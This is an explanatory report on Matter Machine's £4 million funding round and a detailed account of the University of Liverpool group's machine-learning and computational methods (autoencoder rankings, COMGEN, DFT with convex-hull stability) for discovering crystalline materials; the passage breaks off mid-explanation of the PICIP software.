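# Matter Machine's £4 million funding round and AI-guided discovery of crystalline materials

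## What is Matter Machine, and what was announced in October 2026?

Matter Machine is a British company that uses artificial intelligence to search for new inorganic crystalline materials, a class that includes table salt, the silicon in computer chips and the metal oxides in rechargeable batteries. It was spun out of the University of Liverpool to commercialise research from the group of Matt Rosseinsky, a professor of inorganic chemistry. On 12 October 2026 IP Group, a London-listed investor in young science companies, announced that it had led a £4 million funding round for Matter Machine. It also announced that Gordon Sanghera, the former chief executive of the DNA-sequencing company Oxford Nanopore, had joined Matter Machine to lead its commercial side.

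### The kind of material the company is looking for

An inorganic crystalline material is a solid, usually not carbon-based, whose atoms sit in a repeating three-dimensional pattern. Table salt is a familiar example. Its composition (which elements it contains and in what proportions) is one sodium atom for every chlorine atom. Its crystal structure (how those atoms are arranged) is a cubic grid, with sodium and chlorine alternating along every row.

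Knowing a material's composition is not enough to know its structure, or vice versa. Magnesium oxide has the same atomic arrangement as salt but contains different elements. Under roughly 300,000 times atmospheric pressure, salt's atoms rearrange so that each has eight neighbours instead of six, but the ratio is still one sodium to one chlorine. Anyone looking for a new material therefore has to find out which elements to combine, in what proportions they form a compound, and how the atoms in that compound are arranged.

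Chemists in this field search for new phases. A phase is a distinct solid with its own structure and its own composition, or a narrow range of compositions. Low-sodium supermarket salt, for example, looks like a single white powder but contains two phases, because each grain is either sodium chloride or potassium chloride. Furnaces often produce the same kind of mixture. A chemist can heat four elements together in the hope of making a new compound and get a powder of three known ones. To claim a new phase, the chemist has to show that part of the powder matches no known compound, and then work out what that part is.

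Discovery, in this strict sense, means making a new material and identifying it in a laboratory. A material that a computer has proposed but nobody has made is only a candidate. Matter Machine's stated aim, to speed up the "identification and optimisation of novel materials", could cover either discoveries or candidates.

Industry cares about new phases because a solid's useful properties depend on both its composition and its structure. Many lithium-ion batteries contain lithium cobalt oxide, in which cobalt and oxygen form flat layers with lithium between them. The lithium moves out when the battery charges and back in when it discharges. The same elements arranged without those open layers make a much worse electrode. Oil refineries break up large molecules with zeolites, crystals of silicon, aluminium and oxygen whose pores are about as wide as a molecule, so the structure determines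 which molecules can get in and react. Silicon is useful in electronics because its crystal is so regular that engineers can control how it conducts by replacing a tiny fraction of its atoms with other elements. The small ceramic capacitors in a phone rely on barium titanate, whose charged atoms shift slightly in an electric field.

The commercial argument for AI in this field is that the search for new materials is slow. When Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investor, backed another materials company, CuspAI, in July, it said that finding a new material can take decades of laboratory work. Greg Smith, the chief executive of IP Group, made a similar case for Matter Machine, saying the Liverpool group's work "could dramatically shorten the time required to develop new materials". He described this as a possibility and gave no estimate of the time saved.

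### The round and its investors

Young companies tend to raise money in rounds, selling some of their shares each time. The Series A is usually the first large round from venture capital funds, which invest in many risky companies in the hope that a few grow enormously. A smaller pre-Series A round usually funds the company until it has enough to show, such as a working product or a first paying partner, to persuade the bigger funds to invest.

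Matter Machine raised £4 million in a round that IP Group described as oversubscribed, meaning that investors offered more than the company had set out to raise. That is a good sign, but the announcement doesn't include a figure for the excess.

IP Group led the round, a role that normally includes negotiating the terms on which the others invest. The second investor in the headline is Northern Gritstone, an investment company that backs businesses from universities in the north of England. Northern Gritstone puts its own contribution at £1.1 million, a little over a quarter of the total if all of it went into this round. The split of the remaining £2.9 million or so between IP Group and the other four named investors is not public. Those four are:

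- the University of Liverpool Enterprise Fund, the university's own investment fund;
- Norrsken Evolve, a Swedish venture capital fund that, according to Saminvest, one of its backers, makes early investments mainly in Nordic and European companies with a social or environmental purpose;
- LYVA Labs, which has £10.5 million behind it from the Liverpool City Region Combined Authority, according to Bdaily's *University spin-out secures funding boost* (2025);
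- the Northern Universities Venture Fund, which the fund manager Parkwalk runs.

Several of the six investors have ties to one another or to the University of Liverpool, so the list is weaker evidence of outside enthusiasm than its length suggests. Norrsken Evolve is the clearest outsider. Parkwalk belongs to IP Group and manages funds under the Enterprise Investment Scheme, a British tax relief for people who buy shares in small companies. Parkwalk also set up the Northern Universities Venture Fund with Northern Gritstone, as its chief executive explained in Tech.eu's *Northern Gritstone raises fund for UK Northern University science and technology investments* (2025). The University of Liverpool's *University announces investment partnership with Northern Gritstone* (2025) describes a multi-year agreement from May 2025 that gives Northern Gritstone preferred investor status for Liverpool's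 "deeptech" spin-outs (companies that rest on new science or engineering). The university also invested in Matter Machine, its own spin-out. Such ties are ordinary in university investing, where the same few funds see most of the deals.

The company says it will use the money to hire technical and commercial staff, develop its discovery platform further, and approach commercial partners "across multiple sectors". The announcement contains no budget or milestones for any of these. Ingham (2026) reported in *Matter Machine raises £4m in round led by IP Group*, an article for the magazine Business Matters, that Sanghera is already pursuing industrial partnerships and will try to raise more money.

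### How large is "the largest"?

According to the announcement, this is the largest investment that a newly formed University of Liverpool spin-out has secured. *Spin-out secures £4M to accelerate AI-powered materials discovery* (Stamper, 2026), the university's own version, published the same day, makes the same claim. The comparison covers only newly formed companies, so an older Liverpool spin-out may well have raised more in a later round.

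Within that limit, the claim is believable. The nearest comparison is Apoello, another AI materials company from the same university's chemistry department and easily confused with Matter Machine. In February the University of Liverpool (2026) announced that Apoello had raised £470,000, including £150,000 from the university itself. Matter Machine's round is more than eight times as big. Plasma Fresh, a Liverpool spin-out that sterilises food and equipment with cold plasma, raised £1 million, according to the University of Liverpool's *Plasma Fresh secures £1M seed funding to transform food safety*. There are also fairly few spin-outs to compare, as the university counted 24 new ones in the six years to May 2025. These figures show that Matter Machine is unusually well funded for a Liverpool start-up, but not whether it is well funded for a company trying to discover and sell new materials.

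In the announcement, IP Group also presented Matter Machine as the first investment since the university's partnership with Northern Gritstone began. Yet part of Plasma Fresh's £1 million came from NG Studios, Northern Gritstone's programme for very young companies. Either that money arrived before the partnership, or IP Group was counting only investments from Northern Gritstone's main fund.

### Who runs it

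Rosseinsky trained at Oxford, worked at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey and has been at Liverpool since 1999. The University of Liverpool's *Matthew Rosseinsky* lists many honours, including the Royal Society's Royal Medal in 2025 for his work on designing and discovering materials with digital tools. Sanghera co-founded Oxford Nanopore and led it from 2005 through its 2021 stock market flotation, which valued it at £3.4 billion.

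Sources differ on Sanghera's role. The announcement gives no job title, but says he "has joined Matter Machine to lead its commercialisation strategy". Ingham, whose article came out the evening before, reported that Sanghera joins as chief executive and that Rosseinsky is chief scientific adviser. A photo caption on Northern Gritstone's news page describes Sanghera as "CEO and Co-Founder".

Sanghera is probably the chief executive. Northern Gritstone has £1.1 million in the company and ought to know who runs it, and Ingham's article includes remarks from Sanghera about his fundraising plans that do not appear in the announcement. The official wording is compatible with that title, since a chief executive can lead commercial strategy, and Sanghera's quotation in the announcement is about leading "the company's development and growth", which is a wider job than sales and partnerships. The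 title "co-founder" is less certain because the announcement names Rosseinsky as the founder and describes Sanghera as joining, though start-ups sometimes give the title to an important early arrival.

A filing at Companies House, the official register of British companies, could narrow this down. *University spin-out raises £4m to accelerate AI-powered materials discovery* (Hodgson, 2026), a story for the regional news site TheBusinessDesk, calls the business Matter Machine Technologies, so it may be registered under that longer name. However, the register lists directors, and a director isn't necessarily the chief executive. It matters whether a company with £4 million is run full-time by a chief executive who has already taken a spin-out to the stock market, or by somebody as yet unnamed while that person advises on strategy.

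### What remains undisclosed

The announcement's largest financial omission is the company's valuation, without which outsiders can't tell how much of the company the investors bought. If the shares were worth £12 million in total after the round, £4 million would have bought a third of them; at £20 million, it would have bought a fifth. The announcement also omits the stakes that Rosseinsky, Sanghera and the university hold, and what rights the company has to the university's patents and software. The only extra financial detail from an investor is Northern Gritstone's £1.1 million.

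The announcement also includes no staff count or named customer. It mentions "commercial partners" only as people the company intends to talk to, so it offers no evidence of revenue. It does not identify any material that the company wants to find. Smith spoke of batteries, catalysts and advanced manufacturing, and Sanghera spoke of energy, manufacturing and electronics, which together cover a large part of the industrial economy. That breadth may mean that the method works on many problems, or that the company has not yet chosen one.

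Matter Machine has its headquarters in the Materials Innovation Factory, an £81 million research centre that the University of Liverpool, where Rosseinsky does his research, created with the consumer-goods company Unilever. The centre offers automated laboratory equipment, but the terms on which Matter Machine can use it are not public. IP Group also said that the company contributes to the AI Materials Hub for Innovation, which is mostly a plan for now. The university's *AI Materials Hub for Innovation (AIM-HI)* describes a £100 million project within a new chemistry building that should open in 2031, with the funding still to come from several sources, including industry.

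The announcement lacks a technical description of the platform, which is its most serious omission for anyone judging the science. It lists little more than expertise in materials chemistry, machine learning, automated experiments and characterisation (measuring a solid to establish what it is), which dozens of laboratories could also claim. It omits details that would distinguish this platform, such as whether the software proposes only a composition or a complete crystal structure, how much of the laboratory work is automated, and how many of the software's candidates chemists can actually make.

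The best public guide to those details is the research published by Rosseinsky's group, including its method for choosing which elements to combine. Smith supported that connection when he described the group's "AI-powered discovery work" as the company's scientific strength. However, Matter Machine may be using newer, unpublished methods, or only some of the published ones. The materials in those papers are also the work of a university group, often with collaborators elsewhere, and are not products the company has for sale.

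## How does the Liverpool method choose which elements to combine?

In its published work, Rosseinsky's group searches for a new material by deciding which elements to combine and in what proportions. Antypov, Vasylenko and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of Crystalline Inorganic Solids in the Digital Age*, the group's own account of its methods, call the first decision "how to choose" and the second "where to look". The choice of elements limits everything that follows, because a compound can contain only elements present in its ingredients. The group has published two main kinds of software to help chemists make this choice. One is a neural network that ranks sets of elements by their resemblance to sets known to form compounds. The other, COMGEN, works from rules that chemists write.

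### The size of the choice

Leaving out the elements that are too radioactive or too unreactive to be useful leaves roughly 80. The number of ways to pick four of them is

$$\binom{80}{4} = \frac{80 \times 79 \times 78 \times 77}{4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1} = 1{,}581{,}580$$

A laboratory that tried one set of four elements a day would need more than 4,300 years to test every set. One attempt per set would not be enough, because the same four elements can combine in many proportions. In *Exploration of Chemical Space Through Automated Reasoning*, Clymo, Collins and colleagues (2025) count more than 16 billion possible four-element formulas, even when each proportion is limited to whole numbers up to eight. In many real solids the proportions can also vary continuously, so no list of formulas can be complete.

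The Liverpool group ranks phase fields before it looks at individual formulas. A phase field is a set of elements together with all the compositions that can be made from them. Chemists write it with hyphens, so Li-Sn-S-Cl is the phase field of lithium, tin, sulphur and chlorine. A computer can easily score 1.6 million phase fields, and each field includes every composition of its elements, even those that a list of formulas could miss. But a phase field is a very coarse target. It may contain only one new compound, in a narrow range of proportions that the chemists still have to find.

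### How the neural network scores a set of elements

In *Element selection for crystalline inorganic solid discovery guided by unsupervised machine learning*, Vasylenko, Gamon and colleagues (2021) built their network from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, a catalogue with more than 200,000 entries. They selected 2,021 compounds, each with two elements that form cations (positive ions, usually of metals) and two that form anions (negative ions, such as the chloride in table salt). Compounds with two different anions are fairly rare, but they include important solid electrolytes, which conduct ions and could replace the liquid in a battery.

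*AI aids development of materials with societal benefits* (Cozier, 2021) quotes Rosseinsky on computers comparing "several hundred thousand known materials". That is roughly the size of the whole catalogue, and about a hundred times the number of compounds used for this ranking. The group has since added other databases to its training data, according to Antypov and colleagues.

The researchers then merged compounds that share the same elements. For example, NaV₂O₄F and Na₂VOF₅ both count towards the phase field Na-V-O-F. They described each element with 37 numerical features, such as atomic weight and ionic radius, after considering 40. With too few features, different elements are hard to tell apart, but with too many, a network can learn quirks of its examples. Each set of four elements becomes a list of 148 numbers. The order of the elements has no chemical meaning, so the researchers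 fed in each set in all 24 possible orders.

The network is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder passes the 148 numbers through progressively narrower layers that reduce them to four, and its decoder expands those four back into a list of 148. During training, the software adjusts the network's settings to make the rebuilt lists as close as possible to the originals. It also applies a constraint, the "variational" part, which favours similar rebuilt lists for neighbouring sets of four numbers. This discourages the network from giving each example its own arbitrary code.

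The score is the reconstruction error, the straight-line distance between the original list *p* and the rebuilt list *p′*:

$$E = \sqrt{(p_1 - p'_1)^2 + (p_2 - p'_2)^2 + \dots + (p_{148} - p'_{148})^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction has an error of zero. Four numbers can't hold 148 independent facts, so the network can reconstruct its inputs well only by using regularities in its examples. Suppose, for illustration, that large cations in known compounds nearly always came with large anions. The encoder could then store one size instead of two, and the decoder could fill in the other. The network would reconstruct a new set of elements almost exactly if it followed this pattern, but if the set paired a large cation with a small anion, the network would get one of the sizes wrong and the error would be higher.

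The researchers therefore treat a set with a low error as promising, because it shares the patterns of sets that have already produced compounds. This inference rests on resemblance, since the network doesn't calculate energies or model chemical bonding.

### Learning only from successes

The training data contains only successes, because the database records compounds that chemists have made and there is no comparable record of failures. A phase field with no entry may yield no compounds, but it may also be untried, or someone may have tried it at the wrong temperature. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore chose a method that needs no examples of failure.

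Because of that choice, a high error shows that a set of elements looks unlike the known successes, but not that it can't form a compound. A low error isn't a probability of finding a compound either. The score also doesn't indicate which proportions would work, what structure would result or whether the material would be useful.

Rosseinsky's group wants materials that differ from known ones, but the network gives its best scores to sets of elements that resemble those in known materials. A low error is therefore a reasonable guide to where a compound is likely to form, but a worse guide to finding surprising compounds.

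### What the validation shows

To check that the network hadn't memorised its examples, the researchers split the data into fifths. For each fifth, they trained a network on the other four and measured its errors on the one held back. On average, 79.8% of the held-out phase fields had a normalised (rescaled) error below 0.5, compared with 79.5% of those in the training data. The network therefore handles unfamiliar phase fields about as well as familiar ones, which is good evidence against memorisation.

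The test is much weaker evidence that the ranking can find new compounds. Every held-out phase field was already known to contain one, so the test doesn't show how many fields without one would also score well. A useless model that gave every set of elements a low error would have passed with 100%. This matters in practice because the researchers found a similar spread of errors in the training data, the held-out data and the untried phase fields that they went on to rank. They may simply have picked sensible fields to rank, but a cut-off of 0.5 still hardly separates proven fields from untried ones, so any practical value must lie in the order of the ranking.

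Compounds from outside the training data are a better test. Other chemists had recently discovered one in the phase field Li-P-S-O (lithium, phosphorus, sulphur and oxygen), which came eighth in the group's lithium ranking. The researchers counted three more such cases among the highly ranked fields, plus their own work on Li-Sn-S-Cl. These five cases are encouraging, but the researchers had no matching set of attempts at poorly ranked fields, so it is unclear how much the ranking improves a chemist's odds of finding a new compound.

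### The lithium search

In the 2021 search, the researchers used ordinary chemical judgement to rule out more than 99.9% of the 1.6 million possible sets of elements before the network scored any. They wanted a solid electrolyte for lithium batteries, so every set had to contain lithium. They allowed 15 elements as the second cation, avoiding toxic and very scarce ones, as well as transition metals that might gain or lose electrons inside a battery. They also allowed seven anions (those of nitrogen, oxygen, sulphur, fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine), which make 21 possible pairs. Combining the 15 cations with the 21 pairs gives 315 phase fields, and the researchers ranked the 303 that were unexplored.

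Li-Sn-S-Cl ranked fifth. The researchers chose it over the four fields above it by comparing known compounds that contain three of the four elements in each field. Among those compounds for the top five fields, one made of lithium, tin and sulphur had the highest reported lithium conductivity. The choice led to a new lithium-conducting compound.

It is hard to say how much the network contributed. The four fields ranked above Li-Sn-S-Cl might have worked as well, and so might some far below it. All 303 looked promising on paper, and an experienced chemist could have picked this one unaided. Vasylenko and colleagues claim only that the ranking helped them choose between options they already considered reasonable, and gave them enough confidence to commit months of work to one. The software is far from finding materials by itself, but this kind of help could still be worth money to a company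 because laboratory time is expensive.

In a later search, the group suspected that two anions of different sizes might pack together like the atoms in certain alloys and leave many connected gaps for lithium to move through. The network ranked the Li-Si-S-Cl field first. Antypov and colleagues explain that the researchers chose the ninth-ranked field, Li-Si-S-I, because sulphide and iodide ions differ more in size than sulphide and chloride ions do and were more likely to settle into an ordered arrangement. That choice led to the solid electrolyte Li₇Si₂S₇I. In both searches, the researchers passed over the top-ranked field for a chemical reason that the score does not capture, which fits Rosseinsky's description of a tool that "combines artificial intelligence and human intelligence to get the best of both".

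### Adding a score for usefulness

A set of elements may be almost certain to form a compound, but a useless one. *Element selection for functional materials discovery by integrated machine learning* (Vasylenko, Antypov and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem with PhaseSelect, a model that scores phase fields on their likely properties and their similarity to known phase fields.

The researchers trained separate versions of PhaseSelect for three properties: the temperature below which a superconductor carries current without resistance, the Curie temperature (above which a magnet loses its magnetism) and the band gap, which is large in insulators. They labelled each phase field with the highest value anyone had reported in it. For example, they labelled the field of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen with 100.1 kelvin, even though its best-known superconductor works only up to 93. PhaseSelect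 then estimated whether an unfamiliar field would exceed a threshold of 10 kelvin for superconductors, 300 kelvin for magnets or 4.5 electronvolts for the band gap.

| Property | PhaseSelect's accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the commoner class |
|---|---|---|
| Superconducting temperature | 80.4% | 69% |
| Curie temperature | 86.2% | 57% |
| Band gap | 75.6% | 52% |

The last column follows from the class sizes in the training data. PhaseSelect clearly learned something about all three properties, though least about superconductors. The superconductor result in the first row is also limited because the training data contained only materials with a reported superconducting temperature. The model therefore estimates how high that temperature might be if a field contains a superconductor, not whether it contains one.

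The researchers applied PhaseSelect to 105,995 three-element phase fields, of which 90,029 had no relevant property data. Its top 50 suggestions for magnets all contained iron, and most of its top suggestions for superconductors contained magnesium, iron or niobium. These suggestions are sensible, but a chemist would already think of using iron in a magnet. Vasylenko and colleagues acknowledge that merging compounds into phase fields reduces the bias towards well-studied chemistry but does not remove it. The model also suggested some odder combinations, such as carbon, magnesium and rubidium for a superconductor above 10 kelvin. Those would be a more interesting test of the model, but the study did not go beyond predictions.

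### The autoencoder in 2025

The group was still using the autoencoder in 2025, in a search for alloy-like compounds with "kagome" layers, where atoms form triangles that meet at their corners and surround hexagons. This pattern can produce unusual magnetic and electronic behaviour. In *Topology Augmented with Geometry in the Assembly of Structural Databases*, Gulay, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on 1,039 four-element phase fields and used it to score 454,087 others.

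When no chemist had narrowed the options beforehand, the autoencoder was not very selective, passing 94,039 phase fields, about one in five. A second model, which the researchers had trained to recognise element combinations that form kagome layers, cut these to 4,462. The researchers then shortlisted the 17 fields with the best trade-offs between the two models' scores.

Three of the 17 fields contained known kagome compounds that were in a different database but not in the training data. A fourth contained a kagome compound that chemists had described in 2004 but that was in neither database. Four hits in 17 is impressive, since a random draw from the 454,087 fields would probably have found none. But some of the hits are close variants of familiar materials. One mixes lanthanum with cerium, its neighbour in the periodic table, and another is a tin compound in which a little gallium replaces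 some of the tin. The test suggests that the autoencoder is good at finding relatives of known compounds, as one would expect from how it works, but doesn't show that the method can find less familiar ones.

### COMGEN: rules in place of examples

Clymo and colleagues regard this pull towards the familiar as a weakness of all machine learning in the field, and COMGEN is their alternative. A chemist writes down the conditions that a material should meet, and COMGEN finds compositions that satisfy all of them or proves that none exists. The rules can cover:

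- which elements are allowed, and how much of each;
- whether the positive and negative charges balance;
- the relative sizes of the ions;
- the number of atoms in the formula;
- the starting materials that a chemist would have to use, and their cost;
- how far the composition must be from known materials.

The charge rule is the easiest to follow. Lithium ions carry a charge of +1, aluminium +3, sulphide −2 and chloride −1, so a neutral compound of the four must satisfy

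$$n_{\mathrm{Li}} + 3n_{\mathrm{Al}} = 2n_{\mathrm{S}} + n_{\mathrm{Cl}}$$

where each *n* is the number of atoms in the formula. Li₅Al₂S₄Cl₃ passes, because both sides come to 11.

COMGEN turns such rules into logical statements and passes them to Z3, a theorem-proving program. When a composition breaks a rule, Z3 identifies the cause and rules out every other composition that would fail for the same reason, so it doesn't have to check formulas one at a time. For example, if lithium is the only cation allowed, every anion needs at least one lithium ion to balance its charge, so at least half the atoms must be lithium. This single deduction removes a huge number of formulas, whatever anions they contain. The method can also handle fractional proportions, which a list of whole-number formulas would miss.

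For the distance rule, COMGEN places the elements on a line with chemically similar ones close together. It then measures how much material would have to move along the line, and how far, to turn one composition into another. Replacing some chlorine with bromine is a short move compared with the long one needed to replace it with zirconium. A chemist can therefore require a minimum degree of novelty, which isn't possible with the autoencoder's score.

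The researchers tested COMGEN on lithium electrolytes, with 15 permitted elements, at most 20 atoms in a formula and a fixed list of starting materials. An earlier and stricter version of the query had required one element from each of six groups. COMGEN proved that no composition could satisfy it, so they dropped that rule. They then varied the minimum distance from a representative set of known lithium conductors:

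| Minimum distance | Valid compositions |
|---|---|
| 2 | 214 |
| 3 | 162 |
| 4 | 59 |
| 5 | 2 |

They chose the 59 compositions at distance 4 and began computing an approximate structure and energy for each, but used only the first 30 to finish. Eight of the 30 had energies no more than 45 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom above the convex hull, the benchmark set by known compounds and mixtures of them. The group considers that low enough to justify trying to make a material in the laboratory. Antypov and colleagues' later summary mentions the 59 and the eight but not the 30, which makes the success rate look like one in seven when it was better than one in four.

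These eight candidates are less varied than the distance rule might suggest, since all contain lithium, aluminium and chlorine. Two belong to the phase field Li-Al-S-Cl, where the group had already found a compound. COMGEN's candidates differ greatly from known lithium conductors in their proportions, but not always in their elements. Only one of the eight, Li₅Al₂S₄Cl₃, also did well in a separate machine-learning prediction of lithium conductivity.

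Clymo and colleagues describe COMGEN's results as "provably correct", meaning that they obey the chemist's rules, but this doesn't guarantee that the materials can exist. Li₄Zr₂B₃O₁₀Br obeyed every rule in the lithium search, yet its computed energy was 271 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom above the convex hull, six times the group's limit. Not all the atoms in the computed structure had reasonable neighbours. COMGEN couldn't predict this because its rules cover only composition. To keep the solver fast, the researchers also restricted the rules to fairly simple arithmetic. This excludes some conditions a chemist might want, such as a limit on how much the ion sizes vary.

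COMGEN's advantage is that chemists can see why it produced a bad answer. In another search, the researchers asked for magnesium versions of a known lithium conductor and got mostly nitrogen-rich formulas. They could easily trace this to the magnesium ions, which carry twice the charge of lithium ions and so needed highly charged anions, such as nitride (−3), to balance them. Because nitrides can be sensitive to oxidation, the researchers relaxed the rule on magnesium content, and the next set of formulas mainly used oxygen, sulphur, selenium and the halogens. Chemists can't check the autoencoder's reasoning in this way, because its reconstruction error doesn't show why a combination scored poorly.

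## How does it decide which proportions of those elements to make?

Choosing a phase field such as Li-Sn-S-Cl still leaves endless possible proportions. To narrow them down, the Liverpool group uses software to calculate an approximate crystal structure and its energy for up to a few hundred compositions. The chemists then make a handful of those that look stable. They seldom match the exact composition of a new compound. The compound tends to turn up as one part of a mixed powder, and the other parts help them work out which proportions to try next.

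### Calculating the energy of a crystal

Atoms tend to settle into arrangements with low energy, so an arrangement's energy is a rough guide to whether it could exist. Chemists usually calculate this energy with density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method. An exact calculation would have to track all the electrons together, because each one repels all the others, and this is infeasible for all but the smallest systems. DFT instead uses the electron density, which is how much electron charge there is at each point in space. Physicists proved in the 1960s that the density alone determines the lowest possible energy. They have never found the complete formula that links the two, so DFT programs approximate one part of it, and their energies are good but not exact.

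A DFT program takes a list of atoms and their positions and calculates their total energy and the force on each atom. It can then move the atoms along those forces until the forces vanish, which is called relaxation. The resulting energy is for a crystal at absolute zero, although chemists usually make these materials in furnaces at hundreds of degrees.

### The convex hull

A compound is stable only if its atoms couldn't lower their energy by separating into other compounds. To check this, chemists compare its energy with the convex hull, which is the lowest energy that known compounds, or mixtures of them, can reach at each composition.

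Suppose that elements A and B form one known compound, AB. Chemists set the energies of pure A and pure B to zero, and on that scale AB has an energy of −0.50 electronvolts (eV) per atom. Now suppose that someone proposes a new compound, A₃B. Its four atoms could instead form two atoms of pure A and one unit of AB, so half of them would have an energy of zero and half an energy of −0.50:

$$E_{\text{hull}}(\mathrm{A_3B}) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.50) = -0.25 \text{ eV per atom}$$

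If DFT gives A₃B an energy of −0.20 eV per atom, it lies 0.05 eV, or 50 millielectronvolts (meV), per atom above the hull and would release energy by separating into A and AB. At −0.30 eV per atom, it would lie below the existing hull, and the calculation would predict a new stable compound.

On a graph of energy against composition, the hull is the line a string would follow if pulled tight beneath all the points. With three or more elements, the hull becomes a surface.

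The hull can drop when chemists find new compounds. If someone discovered A₂B with an energy of −0.45, the hull at A₃B would fall to about −0.34, and the candidate would lie about 140 meV above it instead of 50. In a poorly explored phase field, a candidate may look stable only because nobody has found the competing compounds yet.

In the Li-Sn-S-Cl search, the group treated anything within 50 meV per atom of the hull as potentially stable. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but being near the hull is neither necessary nor sufficient for a material to be made.

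A material can exist without having the lowest possible energy because its atoms can get stuck in a higher-energy arrangement. Diamond has a higher energy than graphite at ordinary pressure, but its atoms can't easily rearrange. An example closer to the Liverpool work is a form of Li₄SnS₄ that is metastable, meaning it persists although a lower-energy form exists. Chemists make it from solution or by grinding the ingredients together, and it turns irreversibly into the stable form above 350 °C. High temperatures also favour disordered structures, an effect not included in energies calculated at absolute zero.

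A low predicted energy doesn't guarantee that a compound can be made. The ingredients may react to form something else first, one of them may evaporate, or nobody may know how to make the compound. Antypov and colleagues acknowledge that many predicted structures with low energies turn out to be impossible to make.

### Why an approximate structure is enough

A DFT program needs atomic positions to start from, but nobody knows them for a compound that hasn't been made. Crystal structure prediction means computing the lowest-energy arrangement of atoms at a given composition. The software describes a crystal by its unit cell, a box of atoms that repeats in every direction. *Computational materials design of crystalline solids* counts six numbers for the lengths and angles of the box and three for each atom's position. A cell of 20 atoms therefore has 66 numbers to find, with far too many combinations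 to check one by one.

Relaxation adjusts a structure until small changes no longer lower its energy, but a different structure may have lower energy still. Prediction programs therefore relax hundreds or thousands of different starting structures and keep those with the lowest energy.

The Liverpool group looks for a probe structure, an approximate structure whose energy shows whether a composition is worth trying in the laboratory. It doesn't need to find the lowest-energy arrangement. The true lowest energy can't be higher than the probe structure's, so a low probe energy is an encouraging sign. A high one is much weaker evidence against the composition, because the search may have missed a better arrangement.

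A probe structure usually differs from the real crystal for two reasons. First, the group has to limit the size of the unit cell to keep the calculations manageable. A compound with 3.3 lithium atoms for every tin atom needs at least ten tin atoms in its cell for both counts to be whole numbers, and many searches use much smaller cells. Second, many real crystals are disordered, with two elements sharing the same kind of site at random, but a calculation has to put one particular atom in each place.

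A calculation can help chemists choose which proportions to try even when it predicts the wrong crystal structure. Antypov and colleagues give an example from the phase field of yttrium, strontium, calcium, gallium and oxygen, where the best probe structure led chemists to two new phases, one on either side of it in composition. Neither had the predicted structure, although both contained some of the same small clusters of metal and oxygen atoms.

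### From 244 calculations to one new compound

The Li-Sn-S-Cl search shows the whole procedure. Vasylenko and colleagues chose these four elements with help from the ranking of phase fields, then used two programs to compute probe structures for 244 compositions, with cells up to 13 ångströms (1.3 nanometres) along each side. ChemDASH started with sulphur and chlorine packed closely together and lithium and tin in the gaps, then swapped atoms up to 600 times. XtalOpt started from random structures and altered and combined them over as many as nine generations. The two programs tried up to 1,200 structures per composition, or almost 300,000 in all, and the researchers calculated the energies with DFT. With both programs, one composition, Li₃SnS₃Cl, fell exactly on the hull.

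The researchers divided the map of compositions into a three-by-three grid and picked the lowest-energy point in each square, leaving out any with less than 10% lithium. This gave six samples spread across the phase field, which they heated in sealed quartz tubes.

They then examined the powders by X-ray diffraction. Each crystalline phase scatters X-rays at its own set of angles, so the pattern from a mixed powder is the sum of the patterns of its phases. Four samples contained only known compounds. The other two produced some peaks that matched no recorded phase, which suggested a new one. One of these two samples had the composition Li₃SnS₃Cl. The calculations were therefore right about the region, but the composition calculated to be perfectly stable came out of the furnace as a mixture.

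To find the composition of the new phase, the researchers used simple geometry. Imagine a sample that is 40% element B, and suppose that half its atoms belong to a known phase with 20% B. The other half must make up the difference:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(20\%) + \tfrac{1}{2}u = 40\% \quad\Rightarrow\quad u = 60\%$$

The unknown phase must contain 60% B. In practice, chemists rarely know how much of the sample it accounts for, because they can't calculate a phase's share with the usual X-ray analysis unless they know its structure. They can measure only the amounts of the known phases relative to one another. In this example, they could conclude that the unknown phase has more than 40% B, but not how much more. One sample therefore gives only the direction in which to look for the unknown phase's composition, which is away from the known phases.

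A second sample can supply the distance. The proportions of the four elements must add up to 100% and the charges must balance, so only two proportions can vary freely. Every possible composition therefore fits on a flat map. Each sample gives a line on that map, and the new phase should lie where the lines cross.

For the two Li-Sn-S-Cl samples, the lines crossed near Li₃.₆SnS₃.₆Cl₀.₄. The researchers made this as their seventh sample and got the new phase with only one impurity, the stable form of Li₄SnS₄. The new phase therefore had to lie on the line that runs from Li₄SnS₄ through the seventh sample, along which lithium and chlorine change together:

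$$\mathrm{Li}_{4-x}\mathrm{SnS}_{4-x}\mathrm{Cl}_x$$

The seventh sample had *x* = 0.4 and still contained some chlorine-free Li₄SnS₄, so the new phase had to have a higher *x*. The researchers made more samples along the line, and at *x* = 0.7 their laboratory instrument could no longer detect any impurity. The new compound was Li₃.₃SnS₃.₃Cl₀.₇. More sensitive measurements later showed that the *x* = 0.7 sample contained about 4% Li₄SnS₄ by weight.

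Li₃.₃SnS₃.₃Cl₀.₇ is a poor conductor for a solid electrolyte. At room temperature its conductivity is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ siemens per centimetre inside the crystal grains, but only 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ in a pressed pellet, where lithium also has to cross from grain to grain. Antypov and colleagues put an important threshold for solid-state batteries at 10⁻², about 4,000 times the pellet's conductivity. Even the long-known Li₄SnS₄ conducts better. The new compound's main practical attraction was that it stayed largely intact next to lithium metal while lithium passed back and forth for 400 hours.

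In both the probe structure for Li₃SnS₃Cl and the real crystal of Li₃.₃SnS₃.₃Cl₀.₇, sulphur and chlorine pack together in the same way, with lithium and tin in the same set of gaps. But the calculation gave every atom a fixed place, whereas in the real crystal sulphur and chlorine share their sites at random, as do lithium and tin. The real crystal also has extra lithium in a second set of gaps that the probe structure leaves empty. Vasylenko and colleagues conclude that lithium moves through the crystal mainly along those gaps, so although the probe structure helped lead the researchers to the material, it lacked the feature that matters most for conductivity.

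### PICIP: aiming the next sample

The crossing lines had suggested *x* = 0.4, but the correct value was 0.7. Some error is inevitable, because X-ray analysis gives only estimates of how much of each phase a powder contains. A small error tilts the line, and the further away the unknown phase is, the further the line misses it. With three or more samples, the lines almost never cross at a single point.

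Ritchie, Gaultois and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Isolation of Crystalline Inorganic Phases*, introduced software called PICIP to deal with this. It starts from the same geometry. If *s* is the overall composition of the sample and *k* is the average composition of its known phases, the unknown phase *u* must satisfy

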